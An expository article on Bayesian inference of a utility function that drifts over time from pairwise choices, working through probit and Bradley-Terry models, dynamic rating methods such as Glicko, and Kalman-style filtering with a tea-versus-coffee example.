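# Bayesian inference about a utility function that changes over time, from pairwise choices

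## Utility as an unknown quantity: learning a fixed utility function from choices

Bayesian inference about a changing utility function draws on statistics and decision theory. An observer sees an agent choose between pairs of options and uses those choices to infer what the agent likes. The result is a probability distribution over the agent's *utility function*, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Because tastes can change, a choice made last year is evidence about last year's utility function, and the observer has to decide how much weight to give it when inferring today's.

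The theory comes from several fields. Psychologists developed the first models of noisy comparison in the 1920s. Statisticians began using them for taste tests after 1950, and people who rate chess players worked out much of the mathematics of quantities that drift. In their work, a player's skill corresponds to an option's utility, and a win to a choice. More recently, developers of large language models have fitted one of the same formulas to human judgments about which of two answers is better.

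A small example contains most of the difficulties. Once a week, an agent chooses tea or coffee. Let d be the utility of tea minus the utility of coffee. The agent chooses tea in week 1 and coffee in week 2, and an observer wants to form a belief about d after each week. Suppose first that d never changes.

### Choices without noise

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain that when the number of options is finite, a utility function u with u(x) > u(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y exists if and only if the preferences meet two conditions. Asymmetry means that an agent who prefers tea to coffee does not also prefer coffee to tea.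 Negative transitivity means that if the agent does not prefer tea to water, and does not prefer water to coffee, then the agent does not prefer tea to coffee.

The utility function that represents a set of preferences is never unique, because applying any increasing function to all the utilities preserves their order. An agent with utilities 1, 2 and 3 for water, coffee and tea has the same preferences as one with utilities 1, 2 and 1000. If people always chose the option with the higher utility, an observer could learn the order of the options, but no number of choices would show how far apart their utilities are.

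Bayesian learning is simple in principle in this noise-free world. Each choice rules out the utility functions that contradict it, so the observer removes them from the prior and scales up the probability of the rest. After the agent takes tea in week 1, only positive values of d remain. In week 2 the agent takes coffee, which requires d to be negative, so no value of d is left. The two choices together had probability zero under the model, and Bayes' rule would require the observer to divide by zero.

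People often reverse their choices like this. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak started from this fact in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958). A theorist can call each reversal an error, insist that the two occasions offered different options (a dollar now is not a dollar in ten minutes), or read every reversal as indifference. Davidson and Marschak expected the last reading to make indifference turn up nearly everywhere. They proposed instead to build the probabilities of choice into the theory and use them to measure utility.

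### Noise as a yardstick

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, had supplied a model of this kind in 1927. He was thinking of people who compare weights, shades of gray or specimens of handwriting. Each time a judge looks at a specimen, it makes an impression, and the impression varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value. The judge reports whichever of the two impressions is greater at that moment. Thurstone defined his scale so that the impressions of any one specimen follow a normal distribution. Write S1 and S2 for the most common values of two specimens, σ1 and σ2 for the standard deviations of their impressions, and r for the correlation between the two fluctuations. Then

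S1 − S2 = x12 · √(σ1² + σ2² − 2·r·σ1·σ2),

where x12 is the point on the standard normal scale that corresponds to the proportion of judgments in favor of specimen 1. A proportion of 84 percent gives x12 = 1, and a proportion of one half gives 0. The correlation term has a homely meaning. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes r positive, while contrast between them (a fine specimen makes its neighbor look worse) makes it negative.

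In the simplest version, which Thurstone named Case V, all the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is zero. With that common standard deviation as the unit, the law shrinks to S1 − S2 = 1.4142·x12. Modern authors turn it round, so that utilities go in and a probability comes out:

P(x chosen over y) = Phi((u(x) − u(y))/σ).

Here Phi is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference. The probability of the observed choice given a candidate utility function is called the likelihood, and this form of it is the *probit* likelihood. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, by Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, points out that it reduces to the noise-free rule as σ shrinks to zero.

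The formula also shows that an observer can learn utility differences, measured in units of the noise. Adding ten to every utility changes no choice probability. Doubling every utility along with σ changes none either, so an agent with strong preferences and large noise can make choices with exactly the same probabilities as one with weak preferences and small noise. Widening the gap between tea and coffee while σ stays fixed, however, makes the agent choose tea more often. In the tea example, σ is 1 in these units, and the agent chooses tea with probability Phi(d), which is 50 percent if d = 0, 84 percent if d = 1, and 98 percent if d = 2.

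Statisticians more often use a different curve. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 that each option has a positive "worth" v, and that the chance of choosing x over y is v(x)/(v(x) + v(y)). If utility is the logarithm of worth, this becomes

P(x chosen over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))),

the *logistic* likelihood. They were not the first. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo, who had used the formula for chess competitions in the late 1920s, and lists further rediscoveries. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty separate arguments that lead to it. One of the most intuitive concerns odds. If an agent favors tea over coffee at two to one and coffee over water at three to one, it seems natural that the odds for tea over water should be six to one. Require this for every trio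 of options, and the Bradley-Terry formula follows.

Bradley's worked example is a taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 judgments. The fitted worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. No taster compared the third variant with the fourth, but tasters compared both with the first two, so the model can still estimate the probability that a taster would prefer the third to the fourth. It is 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), or about 62 percent. Bradley tested the model's fit and found no reason to doubt the formula.

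The choice between probit and logistic rarely matters much. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar, and Bradley had said the same, citing a comparison on typewriter carbon papers. If the probit utilities are multiplied by about 1.7, the two curves nearly coincide in the middle but still differ in the tails. Where the probit rule gives the worse option a 0.13 percent chance, the rescaled logistic rule gives it about 0.6 percent, so an observer who assumes the logistic rule updates less after a very surprising choice.

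Davidson and Marschak define utility in a way that gives meaning to the distances on these scales without assuming a probit or logit curve. They call u a utility function if the agent chooses a over b at least as often as c over d exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least as large as u(c) − u(d). If the set of options is rich enough, u is unique except for its zero and its unit. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, also avoid assuming either curve and work from the similar premise that people are more likely to choose what they prefer more strongly.

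The definition fails for choices that never vary. Someone who always takes six cents over five, and always takes thousands of dollars over nothing, would have to value the two gaps equally, which Davidson and Marschak called absurd. The definition also fails when the noise is uneven. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, A, B and C, whose impressions vary by different amounts. Judges would prefer B to A, and C to B, 71 percent of the time, although one gap is 50 percent larger than the other. So "differences in units of the noise" is a safe description only if the noise is the same for every pair, which the standard models assume but the data do not guarantee.

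Both curves also rule out cycles. If an agent picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, the formulas make the probability of picking x over z at least as high as either of those probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as the obvious case that no set of utilities can fit. It also points out that n options have n(n − 1)/2 free pairwise probabilities, which the Bradley-Terry model describes with only n − 1 numbers. This reduction is usually the reason to use the model, since it lets an observer predict choices between pairs that never occurred.

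### Utilities built from features

A separate utility for each option is fine for four variants of a product and hopeless for a shop with thousands. The usual remedy is to describe each option x by a list of features f(x), such as price, caffeine and sugar, and to suppose that the agent attaches a weight to each. Then

u(x) = w·f(x),

where w is the list of weights and the dot means: multiply each weight by its feature and add up. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes an early version by Springall, with the logarithm of worth linear in the features. Put this utility into either likelihood and the features enter only through w·(f(x) − f(y)). Whatever the two options share drops out. If tea and coffee cost the same, a choice between them carries no evidence about how the agent weighs money, however often the agent repeats it. To learn about price, the observer has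 to see choices between things that differ in price.

The unknown quantity is now w, which has one entry per feature, and a choice between two drinks shifts the belief about every other drink with similar features. The list of features is an assumption. If the agent cares about the cup and the cup is not on the list, the model attributes the cup's effect on choices to noise or to some other feature. Fang and colleagues describe a more flexible version in which a neural network computes the utility from the features. Developers train the reward models behind many large language models this way. People say which of two replies to the same prompt is better, and the network learns a score whose differences predict those judgments through the logistic formula.

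Another way to avoid a fixed list of weights is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions. It suits options that form a continuum, such as temperatures. Under a Gaussian process prior, the utilities of any finite set of options are jointly normal, and a function k(x, y), the kernel, gives the covariance between the utilities of x and y. Similar options get a high covariance, so a choice that raises the estimate for 20 degrees also raises it for 21. If the prior mean is zero everywhere, the difference u(x) − u(y) is normal with mean zero and variance k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2·k(x, y). If the utilities of tea and coffee are independent, each with variance 1/2, their difference d has variance 1, which gives the prior in the running example.

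Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate the method with an imaginary resident, Alice, who compares room temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees without error. After 19 comparisons, none of them involving 18 degrees, the posterior distribution of u(20) − u(18) included both positive and negative values. After 40, the posterior probability that Alice prefers 20 degrees to 18 was nearly 1, although she had still not compared those two temperatures directly.

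### Bayes' rule for one comparison

The observer starts with a *prior*, a belief about the utility function before the choice, and ends with a *posterior*, the belief after it. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(u given that the agent chose x over y) = P(x chosen over y, given u) · p(u) / P(x chosen over y).

The first factor in the numerator is the likelihood, which is probit or logistic. The denominator is the same likelihood averaged over the prior, which is the probability the observer gave to this choice beforehand. Assuming the noise is independent across choices, the likelihoods of several choices multiply. *A Bayesian approach to paired comparison experimentation* (Davidson and Solomon, 1973) is an early treatment of the Bradley-Terry model in this way. It uses *conjugate* priors, which keep the posterior in the same family as the prior.

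Now the first week. The prior for d is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, with density phi(d), and the agent takes tea. The likelihood is Phi(d). Before the choice nothing favored either drink, so the denominator is one half, and the posterior density is

2·phi(d)·Phi(d).

This is a bell curve reweighted toward positive values. It belongs to the skew-Gaussian family, which Benavoli and Azzimonti derive as the general form of the posterior for probit choices and Gaussian process priors. With one choice, it can be worked out by hand. Since phi is the derivative of Phi, the density is the derivative of Phi(d)², so the probability that d is below zero is Phi(0)², or one quarter. The observer now assigns a probability of three quarters to the agent really preferring tea.

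Integration by parts shows that the posterior mean is twice the integral of phi(d)², which is 1/√π, or about 0.564. Since d² is the same for d and −d, and the weights 2·Phi(d) and 2·Phi(−d) add up to 2, the average of d² is still 1, as under the prior. Subtracting the squared mean gives a variance of 1 − 1/π, or about 0.682, so observing one choice of tea has reduced the variance by about a third.

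If nothing changes, the probability that the agent takes tea again is the average of Phi(d) over the posterior, which is the integral of 2·phi(d)·Phi(d)², or 2/3. An observer who used only the best guess, d = 0.564, would predict Phi(0.564), or 71 percent, and be a little overconfident. Maximum likelihood, the traditional method for fitting these models, does far worse on so little data, because its estimate of d after a single choice of tea is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition for finite estimates: however one splits the options into two groups, each group must have won at least once against the other. The prior makes this condition unnecessary.

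### A fixed model of a changing agent

In week 2 the agent takes coffee, and the likelihood contributes a factor 1 − Phi(d). The posterior density is now 6·phi(d)·Phi(d)·(1 − Phi(d)), which is symmetric around zero, so the chance of tea in week 3 is back to one half. Because the model includes noise, the two choices do not contradict each other as they would in the noise-free case. The observer would hold the same belief if the coffee had come first and the tea second, because the likelihoods are multiplied and the order of multiplication does not matter. In the Bradley-Terry model the data can be reduced further. Bradley shows that the total number of wins for each option contains everything relevant to the estimates, so the dates of the choices are not needed.

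None of this matters if tastes are fixed, and some authors hold that they are, underneath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites considerable evidence that preferences do change, including studies of habit, imitation, and the link between blood sugar and feeding. A small data set in Bradley's chapter suggests what can happen when choices that reflect different preferences are pooled. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. Their pooled choices show no clear preference among the diets (a test statistic of 1.07, where about 6 would be needed for significance at the usual level), while the test for disagreement between the judges gives 8.30. If the two judges were one person before and after a change of taste, the pooled estimate would not match that person's preferences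 at either time.

The tea drinker example shows how long the error can last. With this prior, and assuming that the utility difference d is fixed, the observer's probability that the agent will choose tea after a choices of tea and b of coffee is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). If the agent takes tea for forty weeks, then goes off it and takes coffee for ten, the formula still gives tea a probability of 41/52, or 79 percent, in week 51. The standard deviation of the belief is by then less than six percentage points, so the observer is confident in a wrong forecast. A choice from week 1 counts as much as one from week 50, so the forecast reflects an average of past tastes, and each further week makes that average harder to shift. The agent would have to take coffee for another thirty weeks before the forecast reached even odds, unless the observer allowed for drift in d and gave old choices less weight.

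## 1975 to 1999: letting the utility function move

An observer needs a model of how a utility function can change over time to give old choices less weight in a principled way. Economists began studying such changes by asking what happens when agents do not fully know their own tastes, and statisticians by studying chess and football, where players improve and decline.

### An agent that learns its own tastes

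The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced *adaptive utility* in 1975. *Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) starts from an asymmetry in standard decision theory, which lets an agent revise its probabilities when new information arrives, but never its utilities. The theory therefore can't account for sequences of choices that are inconsistent with every fixed utility function, such as those in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between lotteries.

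In their model, the agent's utility function depends on an unknown parameter θ, over which the agent has a prior. Before choosing, the agent calculates each option's expected utility, averaged over θ. Afterwards it compares the utility it got with what it expected and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. The evidence may be only that a steak dinner was better or worse than expected.

Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, gives the example of a customer who can have an apple or a banana for lunch and has eaten many apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6, and a banana has utility 1 or 0 with equal probability. A banana's expected utility is 0.5, so a customer who will have only one lunch should take the apple. With two lunches to come, the customer should start with the banana. The first lunch then has an expected utility of 0.5.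 At the second, the customer can take another banana (utility 1) if the first was good, or an apple (0.6) if it wasn't, which gives an expected utility of 0.8. The total is 1.3, against 1.2 for two apples.

The same reasoning applies to a shopper who tries several brands of one product. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such trials as an investment in information. Some evidence suggests that people shop this way. Houlding reports that Erdem and Keane studied three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 households in the United States. A model in which shoppers consider what they will learn from a purchase did slightly better than one in which they always buy what looks best at the moment.

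Exploration breaks the link between choice and utility that the probit and logistic likelihoods rely on. The customer takes the banana while expecting to like it less than an apple. An observer who applied the probit rule to that first lunch would count the choice as evidence that the customer prefers bananas.

Cyert and DeGroot said little about what θ is. Houlding calls each value of θ a "state of mind", which stands for a complete preference ranking. The true value is fixed, and the agent cannot choose it. The adaptive utility of an option is the average of u(option | θ) over the agent's belief about θ.

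That average depends on how the utility functions are scaled. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one assigning options A and B utilities of 2 and 4, and the other assigning them 1 and 0. B has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Multiplying the second function by three doesn't change the preferences it represents, but A then has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. The agent therefore has to put the utility functions on a common scale before averaging them. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier did so by assuming that every candidate utility function has the same best option and the same worst one. Houlding objects that this assumption excludes the fruit customer, who is unsure whether apples or bananas are best. Houlding instead has the agent compare combinations of an option and a state of mind, such as a banana eaten by someone who loves bananas, although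 nobody could face such a choice in reality.

An observer who only wants to predict choices can avoid this problem. Each candidate utility function gives a probability that the agent will take tea, and probabilities are already on a common scale. The problem comes back if the observer wants to pick a drink on the agent's behalf.

### Learning or changing

In adaptive utility, the agent's true tastes never change. Houlding doubts that this assumption fits every case the theory's inventors meant it to cover. In one of their examples, a person selling a house receives an offer at the asking price and then no longer wants to sell at that price. For this to be learning, the seller would have to discover something about their own preferences from the offer alone. The inventors also explained fads as consumers revising their beliefs about what they like. Houlding thinks it more likely that the utilities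 themselves change.

Learning about fixed tastes can look much like a change in tastes to an observer. A learner's expected utilities move whenever experience is surprising, and the learner cannot predict the direction, because a Bayesian who expected to like coffee more next week would already have raised the estimate today. The steps therefore average zero, as they do in the random walks that statisticians use for changing tastes. But as a learner gains experience, the uncertainty shrinks and the steps get smaller, while a person whose tastes really change may go on changing for life. Someone who has drunk both tea and coffee for years and then switches probably had little left to learn about either, so the switch suggests a change in taste.

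Other decision theorists did let utility change. In Witsenhausen's theory, which Houlding reviews, agents act at each decision as if their present tastes were permanent, then reconsider at the next one. The theory doesn't need a model of how tastes change, but it can lead agents into commitments that are hard to undo. White gave the agent a list of weights that can shift between decisions in the agent's favor, against it, or at random. Meyer let a parameter of the utility function change randomly according to a stated probability law.

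These theorists studied how an agent should plan. An observer can also use a probability law like Meyer's to infer the agent's utilities from its choices.

### From players to options

Statisticians worked out that inference for sports. Glickman's Harvard thesis, *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters* (1993), considers two easy ways to rate chess players. One uses only the latest competitions, which throws away useful information. The other pools all results regardless of age, as the fixed model does. Glickman wanted a compromise in which the data would determine how much weight to give older results.

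Estimating a Bradley-Terry model that changes over time requires borrowing information from nearby dates, because fitting a separate model to each date can fail. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* that there may be only one match on a given date, and then the maximum likelihood estimates may not exist.

Ludwig Fahrmeir and Gerhard Tutz published a similar approach in 1994. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, credit them with the first use of a dynamic Bradley-Terry model on sports data, but Glickman's thesis a year earlier had already analyzed chess games from the 1988–89 World Cup. Knorr-Held (1997), in *Dynamic Rating of Sports Teams*, describes the two proposals as independent. Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*,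 introduced a much simpler algorithm that extended the approach to tens of thousands of players. This algorithm became the basis of the Glicko rating system.

The formula for the outcome of a game also applies to an agent's choices, with options in place of players and utilities in place of skills.

### The three parts of the model

Each of these proposals is a *state-space model*, in which a hidden quantity moves by a stated random rule and an observer sees only noisy signs of it. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, set out the general form. Write u_t for the utility function in week t and y_t for the choice the agent makes that week. The observer has to specify three things:

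- an *initial belief* p(u_1), which is the prior from the fixed case;
- a *transition model* p(u_t | u_{t−1}), which gives the probability of this week's utility function if last week's is known;
- a *likelihood* p(y_t | u_t), which is probit or logistic, as before.

For simplicity, the model also assumes that this week's utility function depends on the past only through last week's, and that this week's choice depends only on this week's utility function. The probability of a whole history of utilities and choices is then the product of the initial belief, one transition factor for each week-to-week step, and one likelihood factor for each choice.

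For the transition model, Glickman, like Fahrmeir and Tutz, used a Gaussian *random walk*:

u_t = u_{t−1} + e_t,

where e_t is normal with mean zero and independent of u_{t−1}. Its variance is the *drift variance*. The mean of zero expresses ignorance about the direction of change. Glickman notes that it could instead depend on something known, such as a player's age, and an observer could similarly let the utility of hot drinks fall in summer. In the tea example, the difference d between the utilities of tea and coffee follows a random walk with a drift variance of 0.25 per week. A typical weekly change in d is therefore about 0.5, half the standard deviation of the noise in a single choice.

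Short gaps in the record cause no difficulty. If the observer sees no choices for four weeks, the drift adds four times 0.25 to the variance. Very long gaps are a problem because the variance keeps growing. Starting from a variance of 1, two years without data would bring it to 27. The observer would then give a probability of about 70 percent to the agent preferring one of the drinks so strongly that it would choose that drink at least 98 percent of the time. Few people's tastes in hot drinks become that extreme over two years. The random walk is best used as a convenient model for short periods, and later authors have proposed alternatives.

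### Utilities that move together

The analogy with chess is weakest in the transition model. Rating models usually assume that players' skills change independently, an assumption Duffield and colleagues state explicitly. But the utilities of tea and coffee belong to the same person, so they can change together. If the agent gives up caffeine, both fall relative to water, and if it moves to a colder town, both may rise.

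Suppose an observer learns that the utility of coffee has dropped by 1 relative to water. If the utilities of coffee, tea and water change independently and by similar amounts, the best guess is that half of this drop comes from coffee falling and half from water rising, so tea has dropped by 0.5 relative to water. If the changes in tea and coffee have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and are uncorrelated with the change in water, the best guess for tea is a drop of 0.9. The chess model assumes independent changes, so an observer who used it here would be slow to notice that the agent had stopped liking caffeinated drinks in general.

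The correlation also affects how fast tea and coffee drift apart. If the weekly changes in their utilities have standard deviations s and s′ and correlation r, the drift variance of d is

s² + s′² − 2·r·s·s′,

which is the expression under the square root in Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, with changes in place of momentary impressions. Two independent changes with variance 1/8 each give the drift variance of 0.25 in the example. With a correlation of 0.8 it would be only 0.05. As long as the agent never chooses anything but tea or coffee, the observer needs only this one number and can ignore what lies behind it.

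With more options, it helps to build utilities from features, as in u(x) = w·f(x), and let the weights w drift. If the agent comes to dislike caffeine, the weight on caffeine falls, and the utilities of tea and coffee fall with it. Glickman's model allows correlated ratings in the initial belief, but its random walk adds the same variance to every player's rating and no covariance.

A subtler problem is where to set the zero of the utility scale. Only differences in utility affect choices, so the modeler has to fix the overall level by convention. When utilities are constant, any convention gives equivalent estimates, but Knorr-Held shows that this is no longer true when they change. Fahrmeir and Tutz held one team's ability at zero and let all the others follow independent random walks. If water is held at zero in the same way, and tea and coffee each drift with variance q, then the gap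 between tea and water has drift variance q, while the gap between tea and coffee has 2q, only because the modeler chose to fix water. Knorr-Held instead keeps the sum of all abilities at zero and correlates their changes equally, so that the difference between any two has the same drift variance.

### Predict, then update

With the model in place, the observer can process the choices one at a time. Write y_{1:t} for all the choices up to and including week t. Suppose that at the end of last week the observer held the belief p(u_{t−1} | y_{1:t−1}). Before seeing this week's choice, the observer has to allow for whatever may have changed. By the ordinary rules of probability, the new belief is an average over every possible value of last week's utility function:

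p(u_t | y_{1:t−1}) = ∫ p(u_t | u_{t−1}) · p(u_{t−1} | y_{1:t−1}) du_{t−1}.

This is the *predict* step. The transition factor does not include the older choices because the model assumes that u_t is independent of them given u_{t−1}. For a random walk with independent normal steps, the integral leaves the mean of the old belief unchanged and adds the drift variance to its variance.

Then the agent chooses, and the observer applies Bayes' rule with the predicted belief as the prior:

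p(u_t | y_{1:t}) = p(y_t | u_t) · p(u_t | y_{1:t−1}) / p(y_t | y_{1:t−1}).

This is the *update* step, the same calculation as in the fixed case. The result is the starting point for next week, so the observer can discard the old choices. Glickman calls the two steps forecasting and updating and relates them to the Kalman filter, a 1960 method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements.

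The *filtering* distribution, p(u_t | y_{1:t}), is the belief about the present utility function given the choices so far. An observer needs it to predict the agent's next choice. To estimate what the utility function was in some past week t, the observer can also use the choices made since then. The resulting belief is the *smoothing* distribution, p(u_t | y_{1:T}), where T is the last week on record.

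The observer finds the smoothing distributions by working backward. In the final week, smoothing and filtering coincide. For each earlier week,

p(u_t | y_{1:T}) = p(u_t | y_{1:t}) · ∫ p(u_{t+1} | u_t) · p(u_{t+1} | y_{1:T}) / p(u_{t+1} | y_{1:t}) du_{t+1}.

The fraction inside the integral compares the belief about week t + 1 after all the choices with the belief the observer had predicted for that week. If later choices make some value of u_{t+1} more likely than predicted, the formula gives more weight to the values of u_t that were likely to lead to it. The likelihood does not appear because the filtering distributions already contain the information from the choices. Duffield and colleagues point out that this saves work when the likelihood takes a lot of computation.

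### Tea, then coffee

In the tea example, the observer's belief about d after week 1 has mean 0.564 and variance 0.682. For week 2, the predict step leaves the mean at 0.564 and raises the variance to 0.682 + 0.25 = 0.932.

The chance of tea in week 2 is easiest to find by going back to Thurstone's account of noise. Let x_t be d_t plus a standard normal error, so that x_t measures how much the agent's momentary impressions favor tea. The agent takes tea when x_t is positive. Before any choices, x_1 has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and x_2 has variance 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25. Their covariance is 1, because they share the original d_1, so their correlation ρ is 1/√4.5, or 0.471. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ are both positive with probability

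1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

which here is 0.328. Dividing by the probability of tea in week 1, one half, gives 0.656. Without drift, ρ would be exactly one half and the answer 2/3, or 0.667. A week in which tastes may have shifted has made the observer slightly less sure that the agent will repeat itself.

The agent takes coffee. If d were fixed, the two choices would cancel and the mean would return to 0. With drift, the exact mean for week 2 is −0.1465, and the chance of tea in week 3 is 0.458 instead of one half. The order of the choices now matters, since coffee followed by tea would have produced a mean of +0.1465.

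To see where this number comes from, imagine that the observer could see the values x_1 and x_2 themselves and not just their signs. After week 1, the best estimate of d would be x_1/2, with a variance of 0.5. The drift raises that variance to 0.75. In week 2 the observer combines the old estimate with x_2, whose noise has variance 1. The new value gets a weight of 0.75/(0.75 + 1) = 3/7, and the old estimate gets the remaining 4/7. Since the old estimate was x_1/2, the best estimate of d in week 2 is

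(2·x_1 + 3·x_2)/7.

Without drift, the estimate would be (x_1 + x_2)/3. Drift makes the observer less sure of the old estimate by the time a new choice arrives, so the new choice gets more weight.

The real observer knows only that x_1 was positive and x_2 negative. Given those two facts, the mean of x_1 is 0.868 and the mean of x_2 is −0.920. Putting these means into the formula gives −0.1465. This substitution is exact, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.

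Smoothing uses the same averages to re-estimate d in week 1. The best estimate is now (5·x_1 + 4·x_2)/14 = 0.047, down from 0.564 on the evidence of week 1 alone. The later choice of coffee therefore cancels most of the evidence that the agent preferred tea even in week 1, when it chose tea. A little remains because some of the apparent reversal may be a real change between the two weeks.

### How fast the past fades

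After many weeks, the weights settle into a simple pattern. With a drift variance of 0.25, the latest value of x has a weight of about 39 percent in the estimate of the present d, and each earlier week has about 61 percent of the weight of the week after it. A value from five weeks before the latest therefore counts for about 8 percent as much as the latest one. (The observer still has to infer each x from the record of choices, so this describes how the evidence combines and does not mean that a single choice moves the estimate by 39 percent.)

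This corrects the fixed model's mistake in the example of forty weeks of tea followed by ten of coffee. With drift, the ten weeks of coffee make up more than 99 percent of the total weight, compared with a fifth in the fixed model, so an observer using the model with drift would expect the agent to choose coffee.

The drawback is that the observer can never become very sure of anything. In the fixed model, the variance of the belief shrinks toward zero as choices accumulate. With drift, each week adds 0.25 to the variance before the next choice arrives. Even an observer who could see every x would never get the variance much below 0.39. If an agent's tastes were in fact fixed, the drift model would make the agent look less predictable than it is.

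The larger the drift variance, the faster old choices lose their influence. At zero, as Knorr-Held notes, the model reduces to the fixed one. Since the variance usually isn't known in advance, Glickman gives it a prior too. One method in the thesis runs the predict and update steps separately for each of a limited set of candidate values. Each run yields the probability that the observer would have assigned to each tournament's results beforehand, and the candidate values under which those results were more probable gain weight.

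Knorr-Held picks the single drift variance that best predicts each round of matches from the rounds before it. In a long season of American basketball, this method found pronounced trends in the strength of several teams. With only a few rounds of results, a drift variance of zero often scored best on some or all of Knorr-Held's measures of predictive success. An observer with a short record of choices may likewise find that a model with a fixed utility function predicts best, even if the agent's tastes are changing.

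## Why the exact update is intractable

The predict and update formulas fit on two lines, and an observer can work them out by hand for the first two weeks of the tea example. Statisticians still call the exact calculation *intractable*, meaning that the observer can't process every new choice exactly with an amount of work and memory that doesn't depend on how many choices came before. This is a weaker claim than in computer science, where the word describes problems for which the required computation grows extremely fast with size, whatever method one tries. According to Duffield and colleagues, exact methods tend to exist only for state-space models in which everything is linear and Gaussian, or in which the hidden quantity has a moderate number of possible values. A utility function that drifts continuously and is observed only through choices fits neither description.

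### From reports to choices

Suppose the agent reported a number each week instead of choosing a drink, and the number was d plus a normal error with variance 1. If the observer's predicted belief has mean m and variance P, and the report is r, the updated belief is normal with

mean m + K·(r − m) and variance P·(1 − K), where K = P/(P + 1).

In week 2 of the tea example, K is 3/7, the weight that x_2 had in the earlier calculation. These are the formulas of the Kalman filter. They work because a normal prior is conjugate to normal noise and adding a normal step keeps the belief normal. The observer therefore stores only a mean and a variance, however many weeks have passed.

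Fasano, Rebaudo and colleagues (2019), in *A Closed-Form Filter for Binary Time Series*, point out that the Kalman filter would apply directly to the probit model if the observer could see the noisy utilities, which are the values x_t in the tea example. A choice reveals only whether x_t is positive. After tea in week 1, the density of d is 2·phi(d)·Phi(d), which is not normal. A week of drift turns it into

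2·g(d)·Phi(0.73·d),

where g is the normal density with mean 0 and variance 1.25. Coffee in week 2 brings in another factor, 1 − Phi(d). The next week's drift blurs the two factors into a two-dimensional normal probability that no longer splits into a product. After t choices, the belief is a Gaussian reweighted by a t-dimensional normal probability, an exact form that Fasano and colleagues derived in 2019.

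Its description includes a correlation for every pair of past choices. Two years of weekly choices give 5,356 correlations, which a computer can easily store. Using the formula is harder, because predicting the next choice requires the probability that x_1, x_2 and so on all have the observed signs. The arcsine formula gives this probability for two weeks, and a similar formula for three weeks gives the 0.458 chance of tea in week 3. From four weeks on, no formula in elementary functions covers the general case, so the observer has to integrate numerically. Fasano and colleagues find numerical integration efficient for short records but impractical for long ones.

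The description of the belief grows because d drifts. If d were fixed, the belief after a choices of tea and b of coffee would be proportional to phi(d)·Phi(d)^a·(1 − Phi(d))^b, and the counts a and b would be enough to describe it. When d changes, the order of the choices also matters, so the counts are not enough.

The logistic likelihood is even less convenient, because computing the mean of d requires numerical integration after just one choice. With the same prior, a single choice of tea moves that mean to about 0.41.

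### Options that become linked

With more than two options, each comparison also links the beliefs about the two options compared. Suppose tea, coffee and water start with independent utilities, each with mean 0 and variance 1/2, and there is no drift. When the agent chooses tea over coffee, the estimates become 0.28 for tea and −0.28 for coffee. The two utilities also become correlated, at about 0.19, because the choice is evidence about their difference but not their sum.

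Now the agent chooses water over tea. The estimate for water rises to 0.34 and the estimate for tea falls back to 0. The estimate for coffee also falls, from −0.28 to −0.34, although coffee wasn't an option. If tea is worse than it seemed, it's more likely that the agent chose it over coffee earlier because coffee was bad.

An observer who kept a separate belief for each option would miss the correlations between their utilities. A thousand options have 499,500 pairs, and as the agent compares more of them, almost every utility becomes correlated with every other. In the Kalman filter, a covariance matrix captures all these correlations. When the observations are choices, the joint belief isn't Gaussian, so the covariances don't describe it completely. Most rating systems discard the correlations between players, which Duffield and colleagues attribute to the practical difficulty of representing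 many correlated quantities.

### Grids and unknown drift

For tea and coffee alone, the observer can get around the missing formulas by replacing the continuous range of utilities with a grid. The observer places a few hundred points across the plausible range of d, stores a probability for each, and carries out the predict and update steps by addition and multiplication. The error is tiny, and the amount of computation per week is constant.

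The method fails when there are many options, because the grid has to cover every combination of utilities. With 50 points for each of 5 options, the grid has 50⁵ cells, or 312.5 million. Since only differences in utility affect choices, the observer can fix one option at zero, which reduces this to 6.25 million. But each further option multiplies the number by 50, so ten options need about 2 quadrillion cells. Computing utilities from features of the options makes the grid manageable only if there are few features.

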